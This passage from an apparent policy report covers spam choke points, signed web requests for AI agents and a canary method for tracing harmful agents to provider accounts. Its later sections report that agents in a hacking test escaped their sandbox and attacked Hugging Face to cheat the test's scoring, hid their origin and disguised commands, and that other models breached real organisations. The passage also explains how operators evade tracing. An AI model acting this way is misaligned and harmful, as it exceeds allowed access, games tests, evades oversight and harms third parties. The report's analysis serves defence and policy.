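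The researchers then placed more than 100 orders with payment cards. The card records showed which bank processed each payment for the seller. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

This matters because spammers can replace the other parts cheaply. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes for a few dollars and rent another server almost as quickly. Opening a new merchant account takes days or weeks and requires money up front and a bank willing to take the risk. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that spammers used, which would require cooperation from far fewer companies than cleaning up every mail server or home computer.

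Later events gave the proposal some support. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which then put pressure on the sellers' banks. Some programmes lost the ability to take card payments and closed. Others found new banks or screened their customers more carefully to keep out investigators.

The method works only against spam that sells goods by card, since a phisher who steals a password does not need a merchant account. The study also describes the concentration as it was in 2010, and it might not have lasted long if card issuers everywhere had acted on it. Still, the study offers a useful way to choose where to intervene, by comparing how long an offender takes to replace each supplier.

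### Mistakes, small mail servers and the power of a few companies

Receivers also refuse mail that people want. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a 2025 blog post about the new rules, one sender said Outlook was rejecting business-critical mail even though it passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another commenter suggested that the domains might not match, but such a message should fail DMARC, so either the sender had misread the results or Outlook had made a mistake. On its support site for senders, Microsoft has acknowledged a problem that caused it to reject mail from certain internet addresses at higher rates.

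These are isolated examples, and nobody outside the large companies can count the errors. A sender may never learn that a message went to a spam folder, and the recipient does not know to look for it.

Small operators have the most trouble getting their mail delivered. Someone who runs a mail server for a club or a small business can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC in an afternoon, but building a good reputation takes longer. A rented server may come with an address that a previous customer used for spam, or one that sits among spammers' addresses. The server may also send too little mail for a receiver to judge it on its own record. Google offers formal help with delivery problems to bulk senders who meet all its requirements, which doesn't help someone who sends 50 messages a day. Many small operators give up and pay a large provider to send their mail, which concentrates email further.

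Email was already fairly concentrated in 2004, when CAN-SPAM was new and seven companies held over half the market for consumer accounts. The bulk-sender rules worked because of that concentration. A sender can ignore a small mail host's demands, but hardly any business can do without reaching Gmail users. Google and Yahoo could therefore impose requirements in four months that a regulator would have needed years to adopt.

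Google could move this quickly because it did not have to publish a draft, answer objections or justify the 0.3% limit, all steps that protect the people affected. A sender who disagrees with a decision cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. The rules were sensible and apply equally to all large senders, but Google could use the same power to impose worse ones. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had deliberately sent its fundraising emails to spam. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2023, finding that the committee had not adequately shown bad faith and that the law protected Google's filtering.

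### Why mailbox providers could refuse mail

Spammers challenged this freedom in court. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, based in Britain, argued that an American court had no authority over it and stopped defending the case. The court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default.

An appeals court threw out that amount in 2007 and ordered the trial judge to look at the evidence of loss. The judge awarded $27,002. In 2011 the appeals court cut this to $3, one dollar for each of e360's three claims, because the company had not produced reliable evidence of what the listing had cost it.

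The courts never decided whether Spamhaus was entitled to list e360, because Spamhaus had defaulted. The case therefore settled less than people often suggest when they call it a victory for blocklists. It did show that a blocklist operator could face years of litigation, and that a marketer would find it hard to prove how much money a refused email would have made.

e360 also sued Comcast, an internet provider that had filtered its mail, and that decision is more informative. In 2008 a federal judge in Chicago ruled for Comcast under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed that law in 1996, and one part of it protects online services from liability when they act in good faith to restrict material that they consider objectionable. Comcast did not have to prove that the messages were spam. Nor did it matter whether e360 had complied with CAN-SPAM, because a lawful message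 has no right to delivery.

CAN-SPAM does not affect whether a provider's policy of declining certain types of email is lawful under other laws. The protection therefore comes from section 230. But in a 2019 case about security software, a federal appeals court held that this protection does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's product to harm the competitor.

Phone companies, as common carriers, got their safe harbours for blocking only in 2020, 24 years after section 230.

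Apart from the legal differences, a mail server can read a message before deciding whether to block it, while a phone company must decide whether to block a call before anyone has spoken. Mistakes are also easier to fix in email. A refused message normally produces an error notice, and a doubtful one can wait in a junk folder, but a blocked call may be urgent and leaves nothing to retrieve later.

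Websites are also free to refuse requests from AI agents, and signed web requests are meant to help them verify who sent a request, as email authentication does for mailbox providers.

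## Signing the web requests that agents make

A website has to recognise a company's agents before it can admit or refuse them, and the usual clues are unreliable. Every request for a web page includes a label called a User-Agent string, which is supposed to identify the software, but anyone can put anything in it. Even honest agents have a reason to use a browser's label, because some pages may not display properly otherwise. When the programmer Simon Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, it was labelled as coming from Chrome.

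Many companies publish lists of the internet addresses their agents use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why these lists work poorly. Agents often run on rented cloud machines, so the address belongs to the cloud company and little ties it to the company renting it. When the rental ends, the same address may serve someone else, and a website with an old list will trust the wrong company. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent company could instead agree on a password with each website, but that is practical only for a few partners.

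Some agents work in the browser on the customer's own computer. Their requests come from a home connection and may use an account the customer has already logged in to, so they look like an ordinary visit. The website can check for signs of automation, such as many requests in quick succession, but an agent that buys one pair of tickets may not show any.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic on the internet (The Decoder, 2026). Bot traffic includes search crawlers and other software as well as agents working for a customer.

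### One signed request, step by step

The IETF is developing a protocol called Web Bot Auth, which lets agents sign their requests much as DKIM lets companies sign email. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft, dated September 1, 2026. Cloudflare delivers and protects web pages for other companies.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to find concert tickets. The company that runs the agent has already created a pair of keys, kept the private one and published the public one in a file at a standard location on its domain. When the agent requests a page from a ticket site, the company's software lists parts of the request, such as the site's name, and signs the list with the private key. It then adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request. Signature contains the signature, Signature-Input records which parts it covers and when it expires,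 and Signature-Agent gives the company's domain.

The ticket site reads the domain and fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, which proves that the file came from that domain. It picks the right key, rebuilds the list from the request it received, and checks the signature. If anyone has altered a signed part, the check fails. The site can keep the key file for later requests. The two companies need no prior arrangement.

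The request that Willison captured contained these fields, although the current draft uses a slightly different format for Signature-Agent:

| Field | Value in the ChatGPT request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Tells the site where to find the public key |
| Signed parts | Site name, method, path and Signature-Agent | Fix which site, type of request and page the signature is for |
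| created | 1754340838 (20:53:58 UTC on August 4, 2025) | Records when the software signed |
| expires | 1754344438 (one hour later) | Limits how long the signature works |
| keyid | A code beginning "otMqcjr1" | Picks one key from the file |
| nonce | A long random string | Lets the site recognise a repeated request |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Identifies the protocol |
| alg | ed25519 | Names the signing method |

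Someone who gets hold of a signed request, for instance from a badly protected server log, can send it again. Meunier and Major therefore require every signature to have an expiry time and recommend a limit of 24 hours.

The damage a copied signature can do also depends on which parts of the request the company signed. At minimum, the signature covers the website's name and the Signature-Agent line. A signature that covers only these works for any request to that site until it expires. A thief could copy it from a request to view a concert and attach it to thousands of login attempts, which would all appear to come from the agent's company. The ChatGPT signature also covered the method and path, so a copy would not work on a different page.

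None of these parts includes the body of the request, which might contain the number of tickets in an order. To protect the body, the company has to add a digest (a short code calculated from the body) and sign that too.

A nonce lets the site catch copied requests, because the site stores each nonce it has seen and refuses any request that reuses one. This takes some work on a large site, where many servers have to check a shared record at the same moment. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to require nonces.

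These protections may still be too weak. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and a colleague feared the mechanism was not secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carried it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The current draft does not require this.

A stolen private key would be worse, because the thief could sign new requests. The company can delete the matching public key from its file, but a website will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it next fetches the file. With the settings in the draft's example, that could take a day.

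### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. Since OpenAI controls chatgpt.com, a website can reasonably conclude that a request signed with that domain's key came from OpenAI's systems. But the website must already know who controls the domain. As with email, a fraudster can register a new domain and produce equally valid signatures. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise their software.

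The signature does not identify the customer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator and classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. (Cloudflare uses "operator" for the company that runs the bot, while this report uses it for the customer.) The working group has excluded end-user authentication from its scope. Meunier and Major also warn against giving keys to individuals, because websites could use the keys to track them.

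If a ChatGPT customer tests stolen passwords on a website, the signature can show that OpenAI's agent sent the requests but not which account was responsible. The website can block every ChatGPT customer or ask OpenAI to find the one responsible. Blocking everyone is unfair to honest customers, but the threat of a block gives OpenAI a reason to police its customers. Email providers cleaned up infected home computers under similar pressure.

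A signature also does not prove that the customer authorised a particular purchase. Sometimes two companies sign the same request, as when one company's agent uses a browser that another company runs remotely. The browser company's signature then shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's owner gave the browser company permission to act.

An agent can add a line stating the purpose of its visit and sign that line, but the signature only proves who made the statement, not that it is true. Signed web requests have no equivalent of the phone network's attestation levels.

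### Who signs and who checks in 2026

OpenAI signs requests from the browser that its ChatGPT Work service runs remotely. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists four companies that host or protect websites and check these signatures automatically: Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel. Websites hosted on Vercel let the agent in without changes to their settings. For the other three, OpenAI gives site owners instructions for making sure the agent is not blocked.

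Google is still experimenting with signatures and signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent software, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which it added to its documentation in May 2026. Websites should therefore keep checking internet addresses as well. Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can send the page first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's future requests if necessary. That is reasonable when the request is to read an article, but checking afterwards is too late to stop a fraudulent purchase.

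Amazon's browser service for agents signs by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, though Lumar's evidence for this is another vendor's website.

A website can also check the signatures itself. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, wrote its own verification software and tested it on real ChatGPT requests. The OpenAI key in its published example has the same identifier as the one in Willison's request. SeatGeek's engineers list several mistakes that are easy to make, such as including the wrong part of a page's address, so smaller sites will probably leave this work to a company like Cloudflare.

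All these companies started before the standard was finished. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025, with two sets of technical standards due to go to its steering group for approval in April 2026 and operational guidance due in August. Less than two weeks later, participants at a meeting raised so many objections that the chairs put aside the detailed proposals and went back to discussing the problem. The agenda for an April 2026 meeting still began with use cases (IETF, 2026). When the working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on September 1, all three deadlines had passed and the group had not yet sent the draft to the steering group.

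### Wendt's lesson from telephone certificates

In *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers*, Chris Wendt (2026) argued that a certificate is only as meaningful as its holder is accountable, and that "if no one can revoke it, it is just a token." He spoke at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in Geneva on March 31, 2026. Wendt is a vice president at Somos, which administers North American phone numbers and sells identity services based on them.

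Wendt argues that revocation has to rest on the law of a particular place. A phone number begins with a country code, which indicates whose rules apply. A national authority can license the phone company behind the number, revoke the licence and prosecute fraud. If an agent's credential cannot be traced to a person or corporation within an authority's reach, there is nobody to prosecute and no licence to revoke. Wendt therefore suggests that agents' identities should also indicate a jurisdiction, and that countries should agree on common arrangements from the start. The phone network is adding such arrangements late, and its cross-border system so far covers only the United States and Canada.

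Wendt also separates identity from permission. In his view, an agent's credential should not by itself give it the right to act, just as holding a phone number does not by itself give a company the right to sign calls.

He did not discuss Web Bot Auth, but his criticism applies to it. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and Meunier and Major state that their protocol has no way to revoke one. A company can withdraw its own key, but no outside body can revoke the key of a company whose agents defraud people.

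The phone network's record only partly supports his argument, because the Governance Authority can revoke the certificates of companies that sign false attestations but has rarely done so.

Email is also a partial counterexample. No regulator can revoke a company's DKIM key, but the signature still helps Gmail track how the company behaves and refuse its mail. Websites can do the same with agents. This works on companies that value their names, but Wendt is right that something stronger is needed for fraudsters who are willing to discard one domain after another. His point about fraudsters holds even though Somos would stand to gain from a system like the one he proposes.

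### The choke-point objection

Someone has to hold the power to revoke, and critics of Web Bot Auth fear what they might do with it. The working group's *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not create any new "choke points" around the identity of automated software. The approved version, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, is weaker and commits the group to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to addressing the effects on the openness of the web.

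Many participants at the November 2025 meeting were unconvinced. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor described a bot that Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, might use to check the price an anonymous shopper would get. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it a different price. Alissa Cooper said commercial companies would be fine, and the group should worry about well-meaning independent developers with few resources. She also doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations accumulated over time could favour a few established bots.

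The companies that deliver web pages are the most likely choke points. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* estimates that Cloudflare serves nearly 20% of the internet. The protocol lets companies sign requests without registering with anyone, but Cloudflare asks signers to register the address of their key file with it. Cloudflare accepts or rejects applications to its list of verified bots, and removes a service from its global allowlist if the service breaks its policies. This removal is a form of revocation, but a private company carries it out instead of the public authority that Wendt has in mind.

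Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that a bot must also have enough traffic to get on the list, and can drop off if its traffic falls too low. The article calls this "quality control for paying customers, and gatekeeping in the broader web context". Both descriptions seem fair. Site owners can write their own rules, but many will accept the default. A small developer whose application fails then has the same problem as someone running a small mail server that Gmail does not trust.

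Two proposals would reduce this dependence on a single company's list. The first, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a "card" on which a company states its bot's name, contact details, purpose and expected number of requests. Anyone could publish a registry, which would be a list of links to such cards. The cards would help a website find out whom to contact about a misbehaving bot, but companies write their own, and nearly every field is optional, including the contact details. The FCC's experience with its database of phone companies suggests that a registry with little checking will fill up with poor entries.

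The second proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would hide the bot's identity from the website. A bot's owner first applies to an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the owner is a registered company, or charge $100, before issuing an endorsement. When the bot visits a new website, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The website (or a service working for it) then gives the bot a credential good for a limited number of requests.

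The website can therefore limit each bot's traffic without learning which bot it is, and the Consumer Reports bot could check prices without giving its name. But the website could not block one particular bot or review what it had done. After a fraud, investigators could trace the credential to the anchor but no further, because the design prevents the anchor from matching a visit to the endorsement it issued. Rescorla and Barnes openly accept this limitation. They also note that a large content-delivery company could act as an anchor, which would leave it with some of the power that critics want to take away. At its July 2026 meeting, the working group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and for Meunier and Major's.

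Wendt's approach fits a company that runs agents for millions of customers. A regulator can easily find such a company, and it has a lot to lose, so a revocable licence could influence how it behaves. The critics' concerns apply to senders like a volunteer web archivist, who has no legal department and would struggle to meet the same requirements. A regulator would also have to process applications from anyone in the world who writes a bot, whereas the FCC's database covers only phone companies.

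### What to do with unsigned requests

Honest companies will have little reason to sign requests if websites treat unsigned ones equally well. Most web requests have no signature, including those that people make with ordinary browsers. Meunier and Major stress that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. The website may reply by asking for a signature, but a person with an ordinary browser cannot supply one.

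The FCC can propose blocking many unsigned calls because most phone companies already have to sign calls. A website that blocked every unsigned request would lose its human visitors. It would have to block only requests that looked automated, but the working group has excluded methods for telling undeclared bots from people.

Signing its requests can even make an agent more likely to be blocked. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on websites that newly join its service (Cloudflare, 2026). The commentary *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* points out that even a verified bot now gets in only if the site owner allows its category. An agent that signs its requests is easy to block under this rule, while one that uses an ordinary browser and does not identify itself may get through.

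Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 websites block agents that identify themselves by signing their requests. Suppose also that all 100 try to block unsigned agents, but each detects them only 30% of the time. An agent that signs gets into 60 websites, and one that does not sign gets into about 70. In this example, signing gets an agent into more websites only if the share of websites that block signed agents is lower than the chance of detecting an unsigned one.

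Websites can change this balance by treating signed agents better, for example by allowing them more requests or sparing them the tests that ask visitors to prove they are human. OpenAI already encourages sites that use HUMAN to let verified ChatGPT traffic through when customers sign in or pay. Gillmor objected that this could create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Signing requires only a domain, a key and some software, so the risk comes mainly from making better treatment depend on a private company's approval.

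Gmail applies its strictest requirements only to bulk senders. Websites could adopt a similar compromise and require signatures only from visitors that make heavy use of the site. Someone checking a few prices could remain anonymous, while a company making millions of requests would have to identify itself.

This would help with overloaded websites more than with fraud, because a fraudster may need only a few requests to each site and could stay below the limit. Even if a request for a payment or a password reset had a valid signature, the website would still have to check that the account holder had approved it.

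## The Hugging Face break-in and a method for tracing agents to accounts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but about a week passed before either company knew whose agents were responsible. There was no equivalent of the telephone Traceback Group to trace the attack to its source.

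The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through flaws in an internal software server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat. OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, so there was no outside customer to find.

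### Two investigations of one attack

The table combines the account in OpenAI's August report with what Hugging Face said at the time.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, but they let the test continue | |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of the software server, and shut it down | |
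| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing | Staff detect the intrusion and stop it |
| July 16 | | The company discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | |
| July 19 | A new alert reveals agents misusing OpenAI's own systems | |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and report them | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them |
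| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI had several chances to notice the break-in sooner and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it. The agents had taken over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. They used the customer's machine as their base instead of connecting from OpenAI's network, so anyone who traced the traffic would have reached another victim. Modal's technology chief confirmed the hack of the customer in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed login details for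 four accounts on other services, one of them to store data.

Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which says that staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's machine while fighting the intrusion. They used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, many of which the agents had encrypted. But when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

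Hugging Face did have some clues. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, though OpenAI's report does not give the date. The server name was a useful lead, but it could equally have meant that the same attacker had broken into OpenAI.

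The login details showed that OpenAI was responsible for the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned this only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Both companies had the same unusual strings of characters in their records, which they discovered because one happened to call the other.

By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to the Reuters investigation in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the investigation contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. An investigator with legal powers can demand a model provider's records, but first has to know which provider to ask. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August.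 This was about a month after OpenAI had identified itself.

### Anthropic's breaches, which the victims had not reported

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open.

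The earliest breaches dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. In one test, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

A tracing system that starts with a complaint could not have found these breaches, because nobody had complained. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review because it had kept the records and knew what to look for. Tracing therefore cannot replace a provider's own monitoring, but it would help in cases like Hugging Face's, where the victim has noticed the harm and doesn't know whom to contact.

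### How the tracing method works

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match the agent behavior a victim observes to an account in a model provider's records. Investigators can already do this with subpoenas and server logs, but Chocron and colleagues argue that those methods are too slow if agents cause many incidents.

Their method uses a "canary", a distinctive signal that someone plants in material the agent will read. Suppose an agent is running a romance scam by text message, and a victim reports it to an authorised body such as a police unit. The trace would then have four steps:

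1. The authorised body takes over the victim's side of the conversation and sends a reply containing the signal. The agent has to pass the reply to its model in order to answer.
2. The body notes the time and sends the signal, with a short time window around it, to each participating model provider.
3. Each provider's software searches the text that its models received from customers during that window.
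4. The provider gets a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can investigate and act on an account itself, or give the results to the authorised body.

When an agent does not accept messages, the body has to guess where it will go next and leave the signal there, for example in a file that triggers an alarm when opened. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the trace fails without implicating an innocent customer.

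Hugging Face could have tried this method, because the agents spent two days reading files on its servers. Planting text for them would have meant letting them keep reading while it tried to shut them out, or placing decoy files beforehand. It might not have needed to plant anything, since the method also works with any long, unusual text that the agent has already read. In either case, OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, so a duty that covered only customers would have missed this attack.

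### Exact strings and combinations of signals

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as an invented order number. The provider searches its records for it, and a false match is very unlikely if the string is long and random. In the tests, the provider found every string that reached the model.

Some strings don't reach the model. A voice agent's speech recognition may mishear a code, and a web agent may summarise a page before the model reads it. Placement also matters. When a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking code, strings in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 24% for strings in a page's hidden metadata.

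An operator can avoid being traced through exact strings by having software paraphrase everything before the model sees it. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use signals that depend on meaning or style, which paraphrasing tends to preserve. In a conversation, these might include a worried tone or a habit of answering questions with questions. On a web page, they might include the page's purpose and layout.

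Each signal is common by itself, so the authorised body secretly picks k signals at random from a larger list and plants them all. The provider counts a session as a match if its software detects at least m of the k. For conversations, the list had 30 signals. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, so even an evader who knows the whole list is very unlikely to guess the selection.

The choice of m involves a trade-off. If each signal has the same chance p of being present and detected, independently of the others, then:

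chance of a match = sum, for i from m to k, of C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i signals from k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software detects a planted signal 90% of the time and finds the same signal by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions. With k = 5 and m = 3, it would correctly flag 99.1% of marked sessions and wrongly flag 0.9% of the others. With m = 4, those rates would fall to 91.9% and 0.05%.

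Real signals are not independent. For example, a page that looks like a shop's catalogue is also likely to have many navigation links. The error rates therefore have to come from tests.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on chat conversations, web pages and security exercises. In the exercises, an agent tried to break into deliberately vulnerable websites to find a hidden code. The table shows the results with five planted signals.

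| Setting | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Found after general paraphrasing | Found when the evader knew the list | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General paraphrasing did little to weaken the tracing method except in conversations. An evader who knew the list of possible signals did much better, by finding each listed signal and rewriting it as something else. This worked best in conversations because each signal appeared in only one message. A web page repeats its purpose in headings, links and text, so the evader has to change all of them.

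The false match rate for web pages is high, but the provider can lower it by requiring all five signals. Doing so reduced the rate to 2.0% but also reduced the share of marked pages found to 86.3%.

These figures come from favourable conditions. An AI model wrote all the conversations, which covered everyday requests for help and had exactly 12 messages each. Real customers' sessions are more varied, so the false match rate could be quite different. In the other two settings, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which gave the software more text to search for signals. Chocron and colleagues did not compare material of equal length, so some of the apparent success may be due to length alone. The false match rate for security exercises is also imprecise. It rests on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more false match would have raised it by about 0.7 percentage points.

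### What evasion costs the operator

The signals are part of what the agent needs to read, so an operator who removes them to evade tracing should end up with a less capable agent.

The tests partly support this. In conversations with nine planted signals, the evader's rewriting made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. An agent that gets a victim's bank or a relative's name wrong will be less convincing. The provider also found more of the rewritten conversations than it had with five signals. It found 47% of them when it required four matches.

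In the security exercises, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six signals and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five signals, the agent did slightly better with rewriting (25%) than without it (21%), but each of those figures comes from only 28 sessions, so the difference means little. Rewriting also reduced the share of sessions found to 71% in the five-signal setting, so nobody has shown how much evading detection this way would hurt the agent's performance. Nobody has shown this for conversations either, where the share found fell to 19%.

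An evader can also drop any session that contains enough of the listed features to count as a match. Because the evader doesn't know which signals the authorised body picked, they would drop many ordinary sessions too. In the tests, they would have dropped 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of security exercises. Losing so many sessions would ruin most scams, so rewriting is the more serious threat.

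Rewriting the text requires a separate AI model. If the operator used a hosted one, the provider's records would contain the original text with all its signals. But the evader in the conversation tests used a model small enough to run on a good home computer, so a determined scammer could avoid leaving those records.

### Why a small error rate still flags many accounts

A trace looks for one session among all those active at the time. Suppose a provider has 100,000 unmarked sessions in the time window, plus the one it is looking for. At a false match rate of 1.5%, the trace would wrongly flag 1,500 unmarked sessions. A session picked at random from those flagged would have about a 1 in 1,560 chance of being the right one.

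Using nine signals and requiring six to match cut the false match rate for conversations to 0.2%. At that rate, the software would flag 200 innocent sessions instead of 1,500, but it would find the right one only 79% of the time. A session picked at random from those flagged would still be the wrong one more than 99% of the time. The authorised body may also have to ask several providers, because it does not know which one the agent uses, and each would produce its own false matches.

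Ranking the results helps, and so does repeating the test. If the agent keeps replying, the authorised body can plant new signals and look for sessions that match both times. At a 1.5% error rate, 1,500 false matches would shrink to about 23 after a second round and to fewer than one after a third. The right session would have about a 90% chance of matching in all three. These figures assume that errors in different rounds are unrelated, which is too optimistic because a session that resembles the signals once may well do so again. A provider should still want more than one match before it treats a customer as a suspect.

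Including an exact string every time would also make sense. It takes almost no effort, and many operators whose agents cause harm are careless rather than malicious and will not filter anything.

### What a duty to answer would need

Chocron and colleagues assume that providers cooperate. A law requiring cooperation would first have to specify who may request a trace. Chocron and colleagues suggest police, platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies, among others. A long list would be risky. If any website could request a trace, the shop that worried Daniel Gillmor could mark its pages and find out that Consumer Reports was checking its prices. A single registered body, like the one that traces phone calls, could screen requests and reject those unrelated to serious harm. The provider could stop an abusive agent without identifying the customer, and release the name only in response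 to a legal order.

The method also works only if the provider still has the text of each request to the model, with its time, session and account. Chocron and colleagues do not say how long providers should keep these records, but the July incidents give some idea. Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and the call that explained it, so a provider that deleted its logs after a week would have lost the first two days. Anthropic's earliest breaches were about three months old when it found them.

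But these logs can contain medical questions, company secrets and private letters. Keeping every customer's text for three months, in case someone requests a trace, would create a target for thieves. It may be better to delete logs on a short schedule and preserve the matching sessions as soon as a request arrives. That would work when a victim notices the harm quickly, but tracing older cases would depend on whatever the provider had kept for other reasons.

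The search also affects privacy. In a phone traceback, each company looks up one call. In this search, software would examine what every customer wrote during the time window, which is more like scanning all the calls made in a certain minute for a phrase. The authorised body would not see unrelated sessions, but the provider's staff might have to read some false matches to rule them out.

Phone companies have 24 hours to answer a traceback request, and a similar deadline seems feasible for exact strings, which software can find quickly. Such a deadline would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, but OpenAI could have been identified days earlier. If the account belongs to an agent platform, the platform would need its own deadline for naming the operator.

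A correct match shows that the marked text reached a model through a certain account, but it does not prove guilt. A scam victim might paste the conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it looks genuine, and the signal would appear in the victim's account. Hidden instructions on a web page can also hijack an honest customer's agent, in which case the trace leads to the customer instead of the attacker. Chocron and colleagues therefore want the provider to review a match before anyone acts on it. A law could also give customers the right to learn about a trace once secrecy is no longer necessary, and to challenge any suspension.

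Chocron and colleagues also want providers to authenticate requests, limit their number and keep a record that auditors can check. Auditors would also need to check failed searches, especially when the provider may be investigating itself, as OpenAI would have been in July. The logs may also need checking in such cases. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

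### Models outside any provider's reach

The method doesn't work if the operator runs the model on their own machines, because no provider has records to search. An agent that uses an open-weight model can still be traced if the operator rents access to the model from a hosting company, which can keep logs.

Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious operators to keep using hosted models, which are more capable and easier to set up, and they cite two recent hacking campaigns that used them. But an organisation with enough computing power can already run a capable model privately. Hugging Face did so during its investigation, after safeguards on hosted models blocked analysis of the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Routine tracing would give criminals another reason to run models privately.

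A search that finds nothing would therefore be hard to interpret. The agent might be running on a private machine, its operator might have filtered out the signals, or its provider might not be taking part.

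## How Anthropic and OpenAI ban abusive customers

A model provider can close an account before any victim complains. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. The companies mostly do this by choice, much as mailbox providers refuse spam, and nearly all the evidence of how well it works comes from their own reports.

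### From a suspicious request to a closed account

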